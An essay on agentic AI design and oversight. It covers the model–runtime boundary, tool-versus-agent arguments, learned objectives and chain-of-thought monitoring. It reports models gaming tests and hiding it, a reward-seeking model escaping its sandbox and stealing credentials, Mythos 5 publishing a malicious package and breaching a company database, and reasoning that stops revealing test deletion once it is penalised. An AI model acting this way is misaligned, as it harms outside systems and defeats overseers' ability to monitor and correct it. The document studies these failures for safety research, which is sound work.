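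*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes where this change takes place. In most current agents, a learned model writes text, and a separate program, the runtime, turns the text into action. The runtime executes commands, stores memories, enforces permissions and decides when to retry or stop. The paper calls the boundary between the two the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind from body, and compares three designs:

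| Design | Where control lies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | Helps with planning and checking but has no standing power to act | Bad advice and over-reliance can still do harm |
| Cartesian agents | Divided between the model and the runtime | Quick to build and easy to inspect | Small changes to the runtime can alter behaviour |
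| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the model | Should cope better with changing conditions | Harder to constrain or audit |

Karnofsky's tool is a bounded service. Reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use moves a Cartesian agent towards the third design, because the model learns which tools to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors. This training could leave a diagram of the system unchanged, even though it moves much of the control into the network.

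*The Cartesian Cut* predicts that developers will keep moving in this direction unless something counteracts the trend, but it is a conceptual paper and tests none of this. Controllers outside the model, such as the Meta-Reasoning Agent, still produce gains, which suggests that the move is incomplete. Some control can also stay outside the model however deep its policy becomes. For example, a runtime can block a command whether the model arrived at it by habit or by planning.

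### Whether tools can compete with agents

People may prefer tools and still build agents if tools perform much worse. Branwen offers a short proof that agents have the advantage:

1. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool.
2. Where other actions don't help, it can therefore do as well as a tool.
3. Where they do help, it can take them and do better.
4. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool.

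He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its drawbacks.

The proof is sound, because the best member of a set is never worse than the best member of a subset. But it covers only the best possible systems, which training may not find. A larger set of policies can also take more data to search, and exploration is risky where mistakes are irreversible. Branwen notes that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent.

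The amortisation view also supports the case for tools. Many of Branwen's examples of useful actions take place inside a computation, and a model that only produces text can learn those too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, became much better at competition mathematics by producing text alone. If training can teach such a model to direct its own thinking in depth, agents keep a clear advantage only in tasks that require gathering new information, changing something in the world or working faster than people can check.

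Speed matters a great deal in Branwen's economic argument, which uses Amdahl's law. If a person's checks take up a share $h$ of the total time and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If a person's checks take half the time, making the AI ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the AI can make the process more than twice as fast. So as the AI improves, its owner gains more by removing the person.

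Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) can serve as an answer to Branwen, though Drexler does not appear to have written it as one. He argues that researchers took their image of superintelligence, a mind inside a rational agent, from an idealised model of human decision-makers. He instead considers how people produce AI systems and what services those systems provide. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources, and many services together can cover as wide a range of work as one general agent. Some services may be agents, but progress doesn't depend on building a single system that pursues open-ended goals. On this view, Branwen's proof makes the wrong comparison, because a tool would compete as part of a large collection of services.

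*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), an essay by an investor, doubts that people will keep to Drexler's limits. Investors reward companies for long-run profit and seldom try to predict how much the companies will spend on research. This gives companies far more freedom than Drexler would give an AI service. Human monitoring is costly, so people will be tempted to give AI systems similar freedom. The essay adds that the comparison with companies weakly suggests people will put off the riskiest steps until the systems are superhuman.

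So far each side has been partly right. Companies now sell agents that work for days, and an engineer could not have supervised the 11-day translation of the Bun code while approving every edit. But the translation was a bounded task, which is closer to Drexler's services than to an agent with open-ended goals.

### Learned objectives

A bounded task keeps a system bounded only if the system pursues it as its developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can ensure this. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that training them for effectiveness tends to make them more driven. They also point out that companies are trying to build agents. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming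 tests by returning the expected values and, according to users, sometimes hid this. The example shows that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence of drive, because a narrow habit of cheating on tests could look the same.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a more exact account of how a trained system could acquire an objective. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything, although its designer was one. If training produces a network that is an optimiser, the network's internal objective may differ from the one used in training.

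Suppose developers reward a system for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The system may learn to look for doors or for red things, and both would earn the same reward. In a new maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, a system that learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

Under this definition, amortisation can produce far-sighted behaviour without an internal objective. The 103-byte table in the two-option example leads a system to run one computation for the sake of a later one, but the table does no search at run time, so it is not an optimiser. Amortisation can also produce a learned search that has an internal objective, which is how Taufeeque and colleagues interpreted their Sokoban network. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but they acknowledge in a footnote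 that search may be neither sufficient nor necessary.

Later experiments tested models' objectives through their behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a model that was supposed to give a random odd number but answered 4 after a stray block of data implied that a grader rewarded even ones. To measure this tendency to follow the grader, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the difference would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

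The test was applied at several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model never made unauthorized attacks before this training. The trained model behaved well when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task.

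Both results show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue reward by means its developers would reject. Unlike in the maze example, the models followed the training signal closely, but the signal did not match what people wanted. Neither experiment shows that the models search internally, so they may not be optimisers as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. This may matter little for the distinction between tools and agents, because the second model took harmful actions whether or not it searched internally.

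### Whether longer reasoning makes behaviour more erratic

A learned objective is more dangerous in a system that pursues it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They sampled at least 30 responses to most questions and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

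Suppose two coding agents each fail half of a set of tests. The first fails the same tests every time, so its error of 0.5 is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second fails a random half each time, so its squared bias and variance are both 0.25 and its incoherence is 0.5.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, safety questions and programming, though not every model did every task. Variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true within a single question: the longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but less consistent. But larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause erratic answers, and a long attempt may just be a sign that the model is struggling.

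Others have criticised the interpretation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long plausible argument can justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the incoherence measure combines faults with different causes and remedies. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it makes hardly any errors. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

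One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the link with length their most robust finding. That link is little evidence of whether a model is pursuing a goal in any one attempt, because an agent could keep the same aim while trying a different route and failing in a different way each time.

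Experiments on agents have mixed results. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents that managed files committed violations at a lower rate when they reasoned, at every model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, among agents that failed, 0.43% of those with the least dense reasoning contradicted themselves, compared with 1.89% of those with the densest. This association is weak, and agents that write more have more chances to contradict themselves.

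Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed the activations of a 20-billion-parameter model as it moved through small grids towards a goal. Before the model reasoned about a move, the probes could recover a rough map and a plan several moves long. Afterwards, the activations contained more information about the next move and less about the map and the rest of the plan. Reasoning seems to have focused the model on the immediate choice, though probes cannot show which information it used.

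The same model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An agent that judged each subgoal by its consequences would have ignored the key, so this behavior looks more like a habit of collecting keys.

### A narrow task pursued recklessly

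In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that a simulated user regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. It decided to publish malicious code there under that name. Registering required an email address, so it tried many providers, then looked for a phone number and for ways to pay for one. About 1,400 actions into the run, it published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

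Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide what the model had done. A separate post, Anthropic (2026), distinguishes models that comply with harmful requests from models that pursue their own motivations. The model in this case pursued an assigned, legitimate task by means that nobody had authorised, so it fits neither description well. A task, the ability to act and a willingness to continue were enough for it to do harm without an objective of its own.

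Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) largely accepted such statements and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdrew that judgement. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly acknowledged that the systems were real at only 1% of its actions.

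The researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the run, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

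The configuration error cannot explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

The incident contains evidence for both views of self-direction. The model went from package to account to phone number to payment, and changed its approach when a step failed. Each step was useless on its own, which suggests that the model was planning over several steps. But its response to instructions looked more like a habit. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, although the reminder was just as relevant. Even a system with fairly shallow self-direction could do this kind of damage if it is persistent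 and can act.

Part of the failure was in deciding when to stop, the simplest metalevel choice. In another incident, an internal research model attacked neighbouring systems after its target machine had shut down. When researchers replayed that run with an instruction allowing the model to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. Plain outcome reward gives no credit for abandoning an impossible task, so models trained with it get little practice at doing so.

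Anthropic has since added impossible training tasks that reward a model only if it accepts failure. In an experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

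## What each view implies for oversight

A supervisor wants to know what a system will compute next, why, and whether there is still time to step in. How much the supervisor can find out depends partly on whether people wrote the system's metalevel policy, which chooses what to compute and when to stop, or training produced it. For example, training on impossible tasks can change when a model gives up, but nobody can read the new stopping rule from the trained model.

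### Explicit and learned controllers

In the two-option example, where A is worth 0.7 and B's chance of success is unknown, a controller could use the kind of score that Callaway and colleagues trained. Before the first simulation, it would log the gain from one simulation (0), the gain from perfect information (0.045), the penalty (0.005), the score (0.0125) and the decision to simulate. A supervisor who thinks the system computes too much can raise the penalty's weight from 2 to 5. The score then falls to −0.0025, so the system will take A without simulating. The supervisor can work this out without running the system.

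The 103-byte table for the same problem contains only "simulate" and "stop", but a supervisor could read all 820 entries and recover the reasons for them by redoing the calculation that produced them. Nobody can do this for a reasoning model, because its policy is stored in billions of weights that also hold everything else it has learned.

| | Explicit controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
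| Estimates | Numbers in a log | Somewhere in the activations, if they exist at all |
| Budget | A setting that a program enforces | A tendency from training, plus any outside limit |
| Stopping rule | A threshold in the code | Visible only in when the model stops |
| How to change it | Edit it | Retrain or prompt the model, then test it |

Explicit controllers are less transparent in practice than this comparison suggests. The forecaster in Re-FORC might estimate a 50% chance of a right answer after another 4,000 tokens. The log shows that estimate, but not how the trained network arrived at it. The controller in the Meta-Reasoning Agent is a language model, so the explanation for its decisions is another chain of thought. The underlying model may also direct its own thinking for thousands of tokens between either controller's decisions.

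If a model directs its thinking through a learned policy, supervisors have to rely on its behaviour and its written reasoning. OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that tests of behaviour are only proxies, because nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet. The post also describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. Contrary to what one might expect, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though the models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe.

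### What a reader of the reasoning can catch

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious passages, so that a person or another program can block an action or examine it further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sets out the case for such monitors and gives two reasons why reading the text might work.

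Transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models, have to write out reasoning that needs many steps in sequence. Information moves only upwards through a transformer's layers, and a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of dependent calculations can therefore pass through at most 60 layers before the model writes a token. After 1,000 tokens, the chain can be about 60,000 layers long. Pretraining on human writing makes the written reasoning fairly easy to understand.

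The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down reasoning they could have done entirely in their activations. Some have even written in plain English that they were about to cheat. This tendency has already helped researchers catch misbehaviour, but further training could remove it. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

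Depth matters for oversight because it determines how much a model has to write. If the limit of seven or eight silent steps from the star-graph experiments holds more widely, a model has to write out any longer comparison of possible computations, and a monitor can read it. Xu and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously, since they tested only one kind of planning. A monitor could still miss shorter comparisons. The best plan in the two-option example looks only two simulations ahead, well within what the tested models could do without writing.

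The amortisation view raises a different problem. Suppose a model with a learned rule simulates B, sees a success and simulates B again. The transcript shows both simulations, and the model has hidden nothing, but the reason for running the first one is missing. That reason influenced the rule during training, and the model never had to work it out again, so the monitor has to infer it.

Even a model that is excellent at silently choosing what to try next must usually write out the object-level work, so its written reasoning is still a useful record. An elaborate cyberattack, for example, involves a lot of this work. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms require such extended reasoning, especially those that depend on planning ahead. But they also point out that a system that already controls something dangerous may need very little reasoning to do harm with it, and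 that this exception grows as people trust AI systems with more important jobs.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this a requirement for safety cases that rely on reading a model's reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would also have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe with what it can do in a single pass. The star-graph experiments provide a small part of the evidence needed, although models trained on a mixture of short and long problems can learn to go much deeper.

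### How training can make the text less informative

Much of the case depends on current training methods. Korbak and colleagues expect that a large increase in outcome-based reinforcement learning could make chains of thought drift away from readable language, since the reward does not depend on whether anyone can follow them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, an early, mild example of this drift.

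Rewarding or penalising the text directly may be worse. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could complete programming tasks by deleting the tests. When training rewarded only the outcome, the model wrote openly that it would do this. When training also penalised it for saying so, it still deleted the tests but wrote long passages that resembled an honest attempt, so the text no longer revealed what it was doing.

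Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may make its reasoning look good too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has exposed its models' chains of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". Korbak and colleagues do not want an absolute ban on supervising the reasoning, because it might make some models safer. They recommend that developers measure how well monitors work during training, publish the results, and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

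Even without any pressure on the text, it may stop doing anything. The forum post compares such reasoning to a vestigial organ, a leftover that was once useful or merely accompanied something useful. The argument goes like this:

1. Early in training, a model writes some reasoning and then an answer. Some of the answers earn a reward, partly by luck.
2. Training makes both the reasoning and the answer more likely, whether or not one led to the other.
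3. Over many attempts, the network may also learn to find the answer in a single pass.
4. From then on, attempts with informative reasoning earn no more than attempts with irrelevant reasoning. Nothing favours the informative kind any longer, and the model keeps whatever habits of writing it has.

Nothing removes the leftover text either. Plain outcome reward lacks the discount in Hanna and Corrado's theorem, so a useless thought can stay indefinitely.

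The post's main evidence comes from a model trained to approve or reject loan applications, with a reward based on a simple unstated rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. After training, its recommendations agreed with the rule 99.5% of the time. When Andy Arditi forced it to give a recommendation without reasoning, it still agreed 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. The post interprets this as evidence that the model mostly didn't need the written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

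That reading is a little too strong. Random guessing would match the rule half the time, so the model kept only about 48% to 63% of its advantage over chance, and some of the text may still have been contributing. The post also doesn't report how often the untrained model would have followed the rule when answering immediately.

A related result explains why a model's written reasoning can focus on irrelevant facts. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. A model that mentions income early in training will probably treat a high income as a good sign and answer incorrectly, so training discourages it from mentioning income. It can still learn the rule without stating it, while its written reasoning discusses something like the applicant's master's degree. When the rule was sensible, mentions of the relevant fact tended to increase.

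The loan rule is simple enough to apply in one pass. If a task takes more sequential steps than the network can perform without writing them down, the text cannot become vestigial in this way. So by this argument, monitoring is most at risk where written reasoning was never necessary, including in many small metalevel choices, such as whether to check a result again. Gandhi and colleagues saw something like this when Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts at Countdown but kept searching.

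### Newer tests of what the text reflects

The most encouraging evidence from 2026 is a report in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that Anthropic trained on paraphrased versions of the model's reasoning without losing performance. This suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text mattered and the exact words did not. Mowshowitz objects that the test used competition mathematics, where a model has nothing to hide. He also reports that earlier Claude models tended to reveal a harmful side task by mentioning it in their reasoning, and that Opus 4.6 did this much less. If monitors depend on this tendency to detect such tasks, they have less evidence than before.

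The cybersecurity incidents test more directly whether written reasoning drives actions. In the replays for Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise just as often even when its reasoning mentioned far more often that the target might be real. A monitor that looked for this belief would have flagged more runs, but the belief's more frequent appearance did not mean that the model would show more restraint.

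Researchers have also tried to measure how easily a supervisor can use a chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade two properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Both are easy to track from one model to the next. But a vestigial chain of thought could score perfectly on both, because the network may not have used the text to reach its answer, even if a person could. To test whether the network used the text, a researcher has to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes, as Arditi did.

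### Reasoning outside text

Some experimental designs let a model reason without writing out its steps. A latent reasoning model can feed its final activations back in directly instead of turning them into a token, or it can run the same layers many times before it writes anything, much as the Sokoban network does before each move.

Reasoning in activations instead of text appeals to developers because activations can hold more information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each has room for 65,536. Repeating layers also removes the limit on how many calculations a model can do in sequence before it writes a word. For example, running 60 layers 100 times allows a chain of dependent calculations 6,000 layers long.

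If long reasoning no longer had to pass through text, a supervisor would lose the argument from necessity. The supervisor could still see an agent's commands, web requests and answers, but would have no advance notice that the agent was considering something and no record of the alternatives it had dropped. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning in words, and they want developers to weigh this loss before adopting a new architecture. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* considers training a second model to translate the internal reasoning into text, but the translation would be hard to check because nobody could read the original.

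At least one efficient design goes in the opposite direction. Aghajohari and colleagues have a model think in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program deletes the model's stored activations and starts again with the question, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 or so tokens of the previous chunk. Training teaches the model to put what it needs to continue in the text that is kept. The researchers wanted to save computation and make no claims about oversight, but the design would help with it because no plan held only in activations can survive from one chunk to the next. A supervisor would know to read the kept text most closely. Habits in the weights survive every reset, so the design exposes plans better than it exposes learned rules.

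This design need not make models worse, either. A small model trained this way did at least as well on mathematics as one trained to think for 24,000 tokens without interruption. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to think for an average of 96,000 tokens would take seven months on one H100 chip with this design, instead of 27. Developers therefore have a financial reason to adopt it, and they also have a reason to adopt latent designs.

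### Budgets, controllers, prices and probes

Token budgets are the simplest measure, and they are most informative if the shallow view is right. A system that directs its thinking poorly needs a lot of computation to solve difficult problems, so a tight budget limits what it can do. A system that learns better control can do more with the same budget. After training, the small model in Zhao and colleagues' study solved almost twice as many problems within 512 tokens as before. A limit that was safe for one version may therefore be too loose for the next. Limiting the length of each context is weaker still, because five chunks of 8,000 tokens, with 4,000 carried over each time, allow 24,000 tokens of thought.

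For agents, a limit on actions may be more useful than one on tokens. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its malicious package, so a limit of a few hundred would have prevented that, but it would also rule out most long software projects. Halting only the runs that go wrong avoids this trade-off and works whichever view of self-direction is right, but someone has to notice the problem in time. Anthropic didn't find one of the four incidents, from January, until August, too late to stop it, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

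A separate controller lets supervisors set budgets, compare alternatives and record decisions. It is most useful if the shallow view is right, because the controller can then do the long-range planning while the model carries out short steps. If the model has a deep policy of its own, the controller governs only the choices that reach it. Developers have a commercial reason to use controllers while these raise scores, as they did for the three frontier models in *Thinking Before Thinking*. That reason becomes much weaker as models improve, because once training supplies the same skill, the controller may only add delay, which developers would have to accept for the sake of oversight.

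Penalising computation during training relies on the amortisation view that training can teach a network when to stop thinking. Such penalties can reduce waste, and one commenter on the forum post expects a length penalty to remove most vestigial reasoning too. The post's reply is that in the loan task this would probably leave no reasoning at all, whereas irrelevant text preserves some trace of how the model once approached such cases. Korbak and colleagues add that a length penalty could lead a model to skip steps that a monitor would need. A developer who wants both efficiency and oversight would have to check, after each change in the penalty, whether monitors still catch as much. Training also builds the penalty's effect into the weights, so a supervisor who later wants more caution cannot simply increase it unless the developer has made the size of the penalty an input to the model.

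Interpretability probes could in principle find plans that a model never writes down. They are most useful if training has built explicit plans into the network, as it did in Sokoban, and they find nothing if a far-sighted choice comes from a stored rule instead of a plan. Supervisors can also miss a plan if they test components one at a time. Ma and Rui found that in Gemma-3-27B, replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, but replacing five at once changed the rhyme 46% of the time.

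Their probes also worked poorly on ordinary prose. Eight tokens ahead, predictions from the activations were no better than guesses based on word frequency, although the same distance posed little difficulty in couplets. Probes may therefore have to target a particular kind of plan, which someone must think of first. The closest thing so far to a probe for metalevel choices is the forecaster in Re-FORC, but nobody has shown that the model uses the same estimate when it decides to continue.

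### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It based this partly on the claims that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. The safeguards include automated monitors that examine transcripts afterwards and restrictions that block some actions outright. The Japanese news outlet ITmedia (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low".

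METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of that argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

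The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Even so, their reasoning matters for both views of self-direction, because a safety argument based on limited capability holds only while the capability remains limited.

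There are signs that the limits on current models may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had much fuller access to internal data, again found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Better self-direction would weaken the limits further, because a model that wastes less effort can do more with the same knowledge and budget. If that improvement comes from training and not from an explicit controller, supervisors will have to oversee a more capable system with no new record of how it chooses what to think about.
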